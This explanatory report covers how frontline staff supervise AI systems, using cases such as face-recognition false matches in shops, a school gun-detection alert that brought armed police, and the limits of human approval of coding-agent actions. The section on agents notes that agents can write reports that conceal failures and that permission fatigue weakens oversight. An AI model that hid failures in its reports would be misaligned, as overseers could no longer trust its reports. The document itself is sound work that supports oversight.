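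Supervisors would have plenty of time to check so few alerts, but little reason to believe them. Someone who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss the gun. Treating every alert as real is also dangerous, because it can bring armed police to a pupil with a bag of crisps, as happened in Baltimore County, Maryland.

Real detectors can be much worse than this imaginary one. In November 2026, TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. Wi-AI had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI its main security system, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said its accuracy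 was nowhere near that. The vendor, CurvePoint, says the school was a test site and not an operational deployment.

Even 95% might not have been enough. If it meant that 5% of harmless pupils set off an alert, a school of 1,000 would have about 50 false alerts before the first lesson each day. Wi-AI also works without cameras and can text its alerts to staff. Staff then have no picture to examine, so the obvious way to check an alert is to stop the pupil and look in the bag.

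The district continued screening with its older OpenGate walk-through detectors, which it was already extending to all five of its elementary schools for $121,000, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). AI detectors can also be useful. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions one district where such a system identified six real firearms. Judging that result would also require knowing how many false alerts the staff had to handle.

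### How long it takes to step in

Researchers have measured intervention times most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves under certain conditions and hand back control when they reach their limits. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these handovers. They define takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. They cite an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds.

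That mean is a poor guide for planning, because some drivers take far longer than the rest. Drivers have also not fully regained control when they start to steer. Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, but some have found that the drivers then have a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Liang and colleagues collected recommendations for warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. From the sources that also reported takeover times, they calculated that drivers needed an average of 2.65 seconds to respond and a further 6 seconds in reserve. In one study, older people preferred a 45-second warning to a 15-second one.

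A warning can also come too early. Drivers who receive a request long before they can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the warning to the driver and the situation.

Frontline supervisors will usually need more time than these drivers. A driver sits facing the road with the controls in reach, and receives a signal when it's time to act. A teacher helping another pupil may get no signal, and has to walk across the room and read a page of conversation before knowing whether anything is wrong. An employer can get a realistic figure by timing some of its slower staff during the busiest hour, from the first sign of trouble until they have stopped it. If the harm happens faster than that, supervisors can't be expected to prevent it.

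This often changes which error is worth asking a supervisor to catch. A teacher supervising thirty laptops can't stop a false sentence from reaching a pupil. But a chatbot may take ten minutes to wear a pupil out, so a teacher walking round the room has a fair chance of noticing.

### How many systems one person can watch

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can manage at once "fan-out". A person can look after other machines for as long as the first one can safely be left alone. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) illustrates this with two extremes. A car needs its driver almost constantly, so nobody can drive two. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

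Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to correct it. If each machine can run alone for nine minutes and each visit takes one minute, one person can handle ten machines, because there is time to visit the other nine before returning to the first.

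Cummings and Mitchell argue that this is too optimistic because machines also have to wait for help. Two may need it at once, or the person may not notice that one needs it. They add this waiting time to the interaction time. If machines in the same example wait an average of two minutes, the limit falls from ten machines to four (nine divided by three, plus one).

In a simulation where people supervised four unmanned aircraft, accounting for the time aircraft spent waiting for an operator cut the predicted number one person could supervise by up to 67%. The main cause of delay was that operators hadn't realised an aircraft needed them. Even in a highly automated version, where operators only had to step in for exceptions, the prediction fell by 36%.

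If the teacher takes one minute to read a conversation and respond, the basic formula allows thirty laptops only if each chatbot is safe to leave alone for 29 minutes and the teacher does nothing else during the lesson. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Under that limit, the teacher could supervise only 21 laptops and would still have no time to teach.

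The number of machines one person can supervise, called fan-out, varies with the job. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 for a search-and-rescue robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight in Olsen and Wood's simulated search task. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a study in which pilots successfully supervised four aircraft in complex situations.

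*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. In military field exercises, a trained commander used a virtual-reality display to send a swarm of ground robots and drones on missions. An algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body sensors and other data, and classed it as overload in only 3.2% of 12,181 readings. But the commander mostly gave orders to groups, and the robots worked out the details themselves. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) found that a person who commands groups sees less of each machine and has less control over it. Commanding groups would suit a warehouse manager who wants the shelves filled, but a teacher is responsible for each pupil and can't supervise only the class as a whole.

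A sudden increase in the number of systems to watch can also make supervisors less accurate. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people short clips of simulated drones and asked them which colour of drone had vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight or more lowered it. The study was small and the task artificial, but the result is a reason to introduce classroom chatbots a few at a time.

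Self-driving taxis reach much higher ratios by changing what the supervisor does. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, although not all the cars will be on the road at once. The assistants answer requests from cars in confusing situations rather than watching the cars continuously, and each car can reject their advice.

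This arrangement needs machines that can detect when they need help and wait safely for an answer. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that several companies design their cars to stop safely, typically at the roadside, when they can't reach an assistant in time. All seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't work out the assistants' workload. The report also describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an assistant gave the car wrong information. A tutoring chatbot that is confidently wrong won't ask for help, so a teacher who only answers requests would miss those errors.

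### Agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, sending messages or making payments, with little or no direction. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that agents produce these steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them. Many products therefore pause to ask for permission, but users who receive repeated requests stop reading them closely.

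Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the percentage alone is weak evidence that users miss dangerous ones. The blog Hyrax reports a more informative test by Anthropic, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). People's catch rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

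Anthropic sells the agent and benefits if it can run without interruption, so the company's comparison calls for some caution. But a decline that steep is hard to dismiss, and a shop manager approving steps between customers seems unlikely to do better than a developer at a desk.

Extra agents make a supervisor's job harder because their requests form a queue. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), agents share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent that asks a question it could have answered from its own material may hold up another that needs the person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any visible failure.

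A frontline supervisor can do more by setting limits before the agent starts. If a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, the manager could cap them at £50 per customer and £1,000 a day, and block the agent's access to customers' saved payment details. Software would enforce these limits however fast the agent worked. The shop could also hold payments until closing time, so the manager can review the day's refunds and cancel any odd ones before money leaves.

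People may also judge a plan better than a series of small steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with about 3% of individual requests. The blog infers that developers read plans carefully and click through the rest. This may be partly right, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors they catch.

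Reviewing the agent's work afterwards has limits too. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can produce reports that conceal failures, so the manager should check the payment records as well as the agent's summary. They also argue that somebody must assess an agent's actions while it runs, since nobody can list every possible failure in advance, and they want developers to build in pauses at important moments. For a supervisor with another job, the pauses have to be rare enough that each gets proper attention. The best places for them are just before actions that nobody can reverse. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail once the agent has done something irreversible.

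### When to choose something other than a frontline supervisor

An automatic safeguard is better when the organisation can state the error as a rule, or when the harm happens faster than a person can respond. A filter can block every request a chatbot makes for a pupil's home address, even when the teacher is looking elsewhere. Filters also make both kinds of mistake, so the moderator's arithmetic applies to them.

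Some errors, such as the swapped formulas in the Dutch probation service, need a specialist to catch them because frontline workers lack the expertise or see too few cases. But the specialist must be able to act in time, because a quarterly audit will not help a defendant who will be sentenced next week.

An organisation should not deploy the system for a task if an error could do serious and permanent harm and neither software nor any available person can reliably prevent it. Nor should it deploy the system if adequate supervision would cost more than the system is worth. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the cost of oversight can undermine an agent's main attraction, its ability to work on its own. In either case, appointing a supervisor who can't provide adequate oversight doesn't make the system any safer.

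In a classroom where pupils use a chatbot on thirty laptops, the teacher could reasonably watch for pupils who are stuck, upset or no longer working. A filter would have to deal with dangerous messages, and someone at the district could compare transcripts across schools to find weak explanations. If the chatbot still isn't safe to leave with a pupil for half an hour, the teacher needs a smaller group or a lesson without it.

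## What vendors should tell supervisors

Supervisors learn some of an AI system's weaknesses by working with it, but the vendor usually knows more from its own tests and other customers' complaints. The essentials fit on one page: what the system should and shouldn't be used for, its typical errors, how often its alerts are wrong in this workplace, the signs that it is failing, what each control does, what to do in the first minute, what the last update changed, and whom to call. At least one large retail chain used facial recognition for years while telling its staff very little of this.

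### Rite Aid's match alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, had face-recognition cameras in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. When the software matched a customer to the company's watchlist, it sent an alert to employees' work phones. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in December 2023, and its complaint describes the information those employees had. Rite Aid settled, so no court has tested the allegations.

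An alert generally contained the watchlist photo, the new photo and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was accurate. The software calculated a confidence score for each match, and low-scoring matches were more often wrong, but the alerts generally didn't include the score.

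Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but the company almost never checked that anyone had received it. The materials covered how to use the app and add people to the watchlist. They mentioned false matches briefly or not at all, and nobody taught employees how to compare two faces. Employees were also supposed to call out the person's name before asking them to leave. This would have been a sensible check, but most entries didn't include a name.

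A one-sentence warning that distant matches were probably wrong could have prevented many of the mistakes. Between December 2019 and July 2020, Rite Aid's system sent more than 5,000 alerts to stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person. In May 2020, for example, employees in the Bronx added a photo that produced over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees complained about false matches of this kind. If Rite Aid had given staff this warning and shown them where each photo came from, they would have had a rule they could apply without understanding the technology.

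Better information would not have prevented every mistake. In one store, the software matched a Black woman to a photo that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". They called the police and asked her to leave before they realised the alert was wrong, although the phone would normally have shown both pictures.

Both vendors had issued warnings, but the notices on their alerts would not help an employee decide whether a customer was the person in the photo. The first vendor's contract disclaimed responsibility for false identifications, and at least some of its alerts carried a notice in capital letters that put the entire risk on the reader. The second vendor's alerts included the phrases "PROBABLE match" and "Discretion is advised."

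The FTC mostly blames Rite Aid, which never asked either vendor for test results. The first vendor had warned that good photos were extremely important, but Rite Aid kept adding blurry ones. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

### Correct alerts and wrongly accused customers

Facewatch and Sainsbury's blamed human error rather than the alerts in both supermarket cases described earlier. SmarterArticles' blog post *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) recounts that an employee looked back and forth between her phone and Warren Rajah's face, then nodded to her colleagues. She seems to have made the check a vendor would want, but she got it wrong.

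Staff therefore need to know that they can pick the wrong customer even when an alert is correct. The camera may have flagged someone at the entrance who has left by the time a manager finds a similar-looking man near the tills. A useful sheet would tell the manager to compare clothing and the time of the alert as well as the face, and to do nothing if still unsure.

Human error can also occur in the watchlist entry, as the blog SmarterArticles reports of a case in Cardiff in April 2025. Staff at a B&M store told Byron Long, 66, that the shop had barred him for stealing £75 worth of goods. On the visit in question, he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. Facewatch again said that its technology had not failed. If the watchlist entry was wrong, comparing photographs more carefully would only have made the staff more certain. They needed to know that a match means the customer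 resembles a photo somebody uploaded, and that it adds nothing to the evidence of theft.

Tech Times UK's *'I Was Scared To Go Into a Shop'* (2026) reports that several more shoppers have since said face-recognition systems wrongly accused them of shoplifting. If a product depends on shop staff finding the right person, their likely mistakes are part of its performance, even though the vendor may be right that staff made the decisive mistake each time. The vendor also hears about incidents from all its customers, whereas a store manager may know only about those in their own store.

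Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* that Facewatch plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters. A manager can't carefully compare two photographs in that time, so the sheet would also have to explain how to tell the police that the match was wrong.

### What the system is for

Experts new to an AI system want to know its general character before they see its reasons for a particular answer. Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Hello AI*, interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the system's strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its developers had designed it to optimise. They compared this to what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

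A shop manager should know whether a face-recognition system is set to miss as few offenders as possible or to flag as few innocent customers as possible, because the manager should doubt its alerts more under the first setting. A teacher should know whether a chatbot's developers wanted pupils to learn a method, finish an exercise or keep chatting.

The sheet should also list uses that people are likely to try but the vendor has not tested. Pupils will ask a fractions tutor about history homework, and some will tell it that they are unhappy at home. If the vendor designed it only for fractions, the teacher needs to know that before the lesson.

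This evidence is limited because the pathologists were highly trained, and the information people ask for doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students because researchers still knew little about how to introduce AI to people without technical backgrounds. Teachers and shop managers are quite different from the people in these studies.

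### Errors that people can learn to expect

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used an online game to study how people learn when to trust an AI system. Objects of various shapes, sizes and colours passed along an assembly line, and a program called Marvin labelled each one defective or not. Players could accept the label or press a button that always gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing the button. The researchers had assigned the defects at random, so players could earn money only by learning when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

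Players did this well when Marvin failed on one simple combination, such as small circles. One player first learned to distrust Marvin on small red circles, then on small blue ones, and finally worked out that colour didn't matter. Scores were lower when Marvin failed on two different combinations. When Marvin misjudged 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't, players barely improved, and only about half chose the best action.

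Even these results probably overstate how easy it is to learn. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying. Players also found out after every round whether they had been right, while a manager who ignores an alert may never learn who the customer was.

Chatbot errors are probably closer to the hardest version of the game. A chatbot that often misreads handwritten fractions will still read many correctly, and it will sometimes fail at other things. One teacher might need months to notice the pattern, but a vendor with thousands of transcripts could find and describe it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) calls such accounts "behavior descriptions", which detail how an AI performs on particular groups of cases.

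*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures for deciding which patterns are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones among cases that fit the pattern.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and 10 of those errors come from 30 questions with handwritten fractions. The coverage is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the error ratio is 10 wrong answers to 20 correct ones, or 0.5. A teacher should know about that pattern. A warning about "difficult questions" would be of little use because, although they might cover nearly all the errors, they would also include hundreds of correct answers.

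The researchers applied these measures to 4,900 school maths problems. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2%. Both models are now old, and if newer ones continue this trend, a list of typical errors will cover even less of what goes wrong. Supervisors should not assume that anything missing from the list is safe.

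In a user study, teaching people the patterns helped them predict when the model would fail, but people and model together did not become more accurate. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know to distrust an answer and still be unable to find the right one. A maths teacher can usually find it, but a shop manager who knows that photos taken at night produce false matches still has to decide whether the man in the shop is the man in the picture.

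Vendors should describe errors with real examples, in supervisors' own words. For example, "It misread this 7 as a 1" will help more teachers than "recognition confidence fell below threshold". Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures. In one experiment they cite, explaining the cause of a failure helped people attribute blame more accurately when the explanation matched their background knowledge, but people felt they understood the robot less when it didn't.

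### How often alerts are wrong here

A general accuracy figure can mislead a supervisor. SmarterArticles reports that Facewatch advertises 99.98% accuracy and that the company judges its own matches. The figure could mean that one alert in 5,000 is wrong, or that the system misclassifies one in 5,000 of the faces it scans. In the second case, a store with 20,000 visits a week could have four false alerts and perhaps only four correct ones.

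The manager needs to know how many alerts are wrong in this store at its current settings, preferably as a count such as "four of the last eight alerts". The vendor can't know this number in advance because it depends on lighting, camera angle and the quality of the watchlist photos. The vendor can provide an estimate from similar stores and an easy way to record what happened after each alert. Rite Aid's second system let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", but the FTC says employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts.

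Supervisors should also see how certain the system is about each case, if its confidence scores have proved reliable. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite studies in which displaying a robot's confidence helped people better decide when to take control, without changing how much they trusted the robot.

### Signs of failure and the first minute

People who aren't given an explanation of a system tend to invent one. Honig and Oron-Gilad report that users build theories that fit their own experience, even without evidence, and often hold separate beliefs about different parts of the same system. Some failures have no visible symptoms, and even trained roboticists often can't identify the cause from the symptoms. *Helping or watching it happen* also notes that users often have to infer the cause of a failure from the robot's visible behavior.

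A vendor's sheet should describe what a supervisor will see or hear when the AI fails and leave the diagnosis to others. A teacher can notice that three pupils have the same strange answer without knowing which part of the software produced it. If a failure has no signs a supervisor could notice, the vendor should tell the employer, who then has to find another way to catch it.

The sheet should also mention intended behaviour that looks like failure. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad, people sometimes mistake a robot's intended behaviour for an error when they don't expect it. A tutoring chatbot may be designed to withhold answers, for example, and a teacher who doesn't know this may keep interrupting it needlessly.

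Supervisors need to know what each control does and what it leaves undone. Pausing a chatbot may stop new messages but leave an incorrect one on a pupil's screen. Removing an alert from a manager's phone may leave it active in every other branch.

Instructions for the first minute should offer very few choices, because people generally react more slowly when they have more options. They should also be specific. In one experiment in the review, people helped robots faster and more accurately when the robots asked for exactly the help they needed than when the requests were general. In another, the robot told people to help it move, reset the system, or contact a technician, depending on the fault, and all participants dealt with the problem.

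Most of these experiments took place indoors with one person and one robot, and little was at stake for the participants. Only 16 of the 52 studies specifically tested people with little experience of robots, and 30 did not report how experienced the participants were. A teacher with a noisy class will find even clear instructions harder to follow.

Finally, vendors need to give supervisors a phone number that a person answers. SmarterArticles describes how Ian Clayton, a retired health and safety professional, rang the number on a Facewatch poster after a Home Bargains store wrongly ejected him in February 2026. A recording told him to send an email. A manager with an angry customer at the counter can't wait for an email reply.

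### What the last update changed

An update can make a system more accurate but its supervisors worse at catching its errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using 150 rounds of a game in which players decided whether to accept labels from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents, so players who accepted every label would earn nothing on average. An update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

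Players' scores improved if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new kinds of error, they scored lower than players who still had the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when to distrust Marvin.

One measure of an update's compatibility is the share of the old version's correct cases that the new version also gets right. When researchers retrained real prediction models on more data, this share was sometimes surprisingly low. One model that predicted hospital deaths became better overall but got only 40% of the old version's correct cases right.

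A high compatibility score can also hide a problem. Bansal and colleagues imagine a doctor who has learned to trust a 95% accurate system on elderly patients. The vendor replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its errors on elderly patients. In 1,000 cases, the new version makes 20 errors instead of 50. If the old version got those 20 cases right, the new one still gets 930 of the old version's 950 correct cases right, for a compatibility score of 98%, but all its errors are on elderly patients, where the doctor has stopped checking.

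An update notice should therefore list what used to work and now sometimes fails, along with the improvements. Vendors can find these failures by running old test cases through the new version. They can also train a model to avoid new errors, which often reduced accuracy only slightly in the same experiments. Avoiding new errors may be harder for a vendor whose product runs on another company's language model, since that model can change for reasons unrelated to tutoring or shops.

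### What to leave to the employing organisation

Employers need more detail than supervisors do, because they choose the product, set it up and decide whether to keep using it. If they pass all that detail on, supervisors will struggle to find the few lines they need during a lesson or a shift.

| Subject | The supervisor needs | The employing organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Suitable tasks and tempting unsuitable ones | The conditions and groups of people in the vendor's tests |
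| Typical errors | A few real examples | Error rates by task and group, and how the vendor measured them |
| Alerts | How many recent local alerts were wrong | Settings, confidence scores and a way to record outcomes |
| Signs of failure | What appears on the screen or in the room | Known faults, including those with no visible signs |
| Controls | What each one does and leaves undone | Who can use each control and change the settings |
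| First minute | One or two actions | A plan for working without the system |
| Updates | What has become less reliable | Advance notice, test results and a way to delay the change |
| Help | One number that somebody answers | A named contact and an agreed response time |

The employer also has to add what the vendor can't know, such as which colleague is on duty and what pupils should do while the chatbot is off. They will probably have to write the sheet together.

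### Instructions for use under Article 13

In the European Union, Article 13 of the AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. These must be concise, complete, correct and clear, and deployers must be able to understand them. They have to include:

- the vendor's identity and contact details
- the system's intended purpose
- its expected accuracy, the metrics behind that figure, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it
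- known or foreseeable circumstances in which its use could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs
- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret its output
- the measures for human oversight
- any changes that the vendor had already planned when the system was first assessed
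- the hardware it needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret its logs.

A vendor that gave a shop chain all of this information would have told it far more than Rite Aid apparently asked for. But Article 13 doesn't cover some systems that frontline workers supervise, such as a British supermarket's cameras. A tutoring chatbot counts as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate learning outcomes, including when it uses the results to steer a pupil's learning. A chatbot that marks answers and chooses the next exercise probably qualifies, while one that only explains fractions may not.

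The instructions are also for the deployer, which in a school may mean the district's lawyers and IT staff. A vendor could report a technical accuracy metric and describe its test data in detail without making a teacher any better at spotting a bad explanation. Article 13 does not require real examples of errors, steps for the first minute after a problem appears, or a plain account of what the latest update made worse.

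A document written for compliance is therefore a useful source for the employer but a poor briefing for the supervisor. It does put a school in a strong position to ask the vendor for more, because a vendor that has measured accuracy for different groups of pupils can hardly claim to have no information about typical errors.

### Secrecy and unread warnings

Vendors have reasons to say less. Detailed test results can help competitors, and thieves can exploit knowing which camera angles defeat a face-recognition system. Lawyers may also worry that a written list of errors will be used as evidence in court. Driverless-car companies have even refused to tell Senator Markey's office how often remote assistants step in.

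These concerns apply much less to a one-page sheet. A warning such as "Matches from distant stores are often wrong" gives competitors nothing to copy. If a detail would help people cheat the system, the vendor can give it to staff in confidence. Teachers may also want some details kept from students, who will answer wrong on purpose if they learn that the chatbot gives up the answer after three wrong attempts.

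The worry that nobody reads long warnings is better founded. Honig and Oron-Gilad draw on a model by the warnings researcher Michael Wogalter, in which people act on a warning only if they notice it, keep paying attention, understand it, believe it and feel motivated. People tend to give up if the text is too long, hard to read or not clearly relevant to them. Grouping information and separating it with white space holds their attention better than a solid block of text, and pictures help. People can stop noticing a warning that is always visible, which is a problem for permanent notices that a chatbot can make mistakes.

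This is a reason for vendors to shorten the document, but not to leave out the few facts a supervisor can act on. A brief alert can point to a longer explanation for anyone who needs it. Honig and Oron-Gilad also advise testing warnings on users repeatedly, because it is hard to predict what will work. An employer could hand the sheet to two or three teachers who have never seen the product, describe a problem and ask what they would do.

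### A sample sheet for a teacher

The product and figures in this example are invented.

| Fraction Tutor | Information for the class teacher |
|---|---|
| Use it for | Practising fractions and decimals that you have already taught. |
| Don't use it for | New topics, marks that count, or pupils who are upset. |
| Typical errors | It read a handwritten 1/7 as 1/1 and marked a right answer wrong. A pupil correctly turned 3/4 into 0.75, and it asked her three times to explain why. It also makes mistakes that are not on this sheet. |
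| Looks wrong but isn't | It won't give the answer until a pupil has tried twice. Step in only if the pupil is losing patience. |
| "Stuck" alerts | In this school last month, 4 in 10 alerts were about pupils who were doing fine. It missed about half of the pupils who really were stuck, so keep walking round. |
| Signs of trouble | It repeats a question. A pupil has stopped typing. Several pupils have the same odd answer. |
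| Pause button | Stops new messages to one pupil. The last message stays on the screen. |
| Stop Class button | Stops the tutor for everyone and saves their work. Only you can restart it. |
| In the first minute | Press Pause, read the last few messages and correct any mistake with the pupil. If several pupils have the same problem, press Stop Class and hand out the worksheet. If a pupil may be in danger, keep the conversation open and follow the school's safeguarding procedure. |
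| Changed on 2 November | It now reads photos taken in poor light. It sometimes reads 2½ as 21/2, which it used to get right. |
| Call | Ms Okafor, extension 214, during lessons. She will contact the vendor. |

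## Giving supervisors the authority to intervene

A teacher who has read the Fraction Tutor sheet knows what the Stop Class button does. She may still not press it if the head teacher has just shown the tutor off to parents, or if she expects to spend Friday explaining why thirty pupils did worksheets instead. She has real authority only if she is allowed to press the button on her own judgement, others will act on her decision, and she won't suffer for it if she is wrong.

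The employer has to decide in advance, for each kind of intervention, whether the supervisor can act alone or needs a second person, who should be told, and who may restart the system. It should also promise in writing not to penalise a stop made in good faith, meaning that the supervisor honestly believed, from what they could see at the time, that the system was doing harm. The promise has to cover honest mistakes, because supervisors who could be penalised for being wrong will wait until they are certain. It needn't cover a manager who switches off the cameras so that a friend can shoplift.

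### An allocation for a shop

This invented example is for a shop that uses face-recognition alerts.

| Act | Who decides | Who hears about it | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissing an alert | Any trained member of staff | Nobody at the time, but the app keeps a record | The duty manager |
| Asking a customer to leave because of an alert | The duty manager and a second trained person, if both think the faces match | Head office, the same day | The duty manager |
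| Calling the police | Anyone who sees immediate danger; otherwise the duty manager and a second trained person | Head office, at once | The duty manager, by ringing the police again |
| Cancelling an alert | The duty manager | Everyone who received the alert, including the police | The manager who cancelled it, or head office, if there is new evidence |
| Pausing all alerts in the shop | The duty manager, alone | Head office, within 15 minutes | Head office, which must decide by closing time |
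| Removing someone from the watchlist | Head office | Every shop that uses the entry | Head office |

One person can dismiss an alert, but removing a customer from the shop takes two, because a mistaken removal does more harm. The second person should compare the photographs before hearing the first person's opinion. Otherwise they may simply agree with the first. In Warren Rajah's case, for example, one employee's nod to her colleagues seems to have settled the matter.

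The manager can pause the alerts alone because waiting for permission could let the harm continue. But during a pause, the shop loses whatever protection the cameras give against theft and violence. Head office therefore has to decide that day whether to restart the alerts, so that a pause doesn't last for weeks through neglect. Leaving the restart to someone else also protects the manager from being talked into it by an impatient colleague. For this arrangement to work, the manager must be able to reach head office.

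The row about cancelled alerts may look fussy, but a school district in Maryland had no effective rule of this kind.

### Kenwood High School

In 2023, Baltimore County's schools began using Omnilert, which searches security-camera footage for objects that look like guns. The vendor's staff review possible guns first and forward some to the district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's trained safety staff then validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations too, but only "for awareness purposes".

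On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends, eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert issued an alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06, two of the district's safety officials and a police representative had looked at the images and cancelled the alert. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer to respond to the report of a suspicious person with a weapon arrived at 7:23, 17 minutes after the cancellation.

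Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, reports that, according to the students' lawsuit, at least six police cars then pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them.

An investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, The Baltimore Banner reports. The principal had opened a link in a text message, then paused the video and enlarged the image. Investigators concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the cancellation message. The principal told them she noticed the message only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police, who had by then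 cleared the school grounds.

Investigators heard that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district provided no attendance logs to show who had been trained. It had held only a few meetings about the alerts and given no individual training. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of by text message, and train executive staff and the police twice a year.

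The district replied that the report confirmed its own review and that it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that November. The district and Omnilert had maintained that the technology worked as intended, according to The Baltimore Banner.

On 17 November 2026 the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials. They allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully and that Omnilert was negligent. They also claim that officials introduced the system with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures. No court has ruled on the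 allegations. Omnilert, the police and the district declined to comment on the lawsuit (Ford, 2026, *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn after AI mistook Doritos*).

The district had assigned authority to cancel alerts, and the people who held it correctly canceled this one within two minutes. But the cancellation closed the alert only in Omnilert's system. The district had also sent the picture to about a dozen others who had no decision to make, and at least one of them could reach an armed officer. The district expected principals to go through its central safety staff, but nobody had to check with those staff before sending police.

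Other mistakes also contributed, including the false alarm raised by the software and the vendor's reviewers and the officers' decision to draw their guns. The principal's mistake is understandable because she had an enlarged picture of what might be a weapon, and reporting it must have felt like the cautious choice. If the district had sent unreviewed alerts only to the people who could act on them, she would have had no picture to report.

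That would also have spared principals many false alarms. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. In a real shooting, however, a principal would hear about it a minute or two later. A district that finds this delay unacceptable could let principals move pupils indoors as soon as an alert arrives, but leave calling the police to the safety staff unless someone sees a gun directly.

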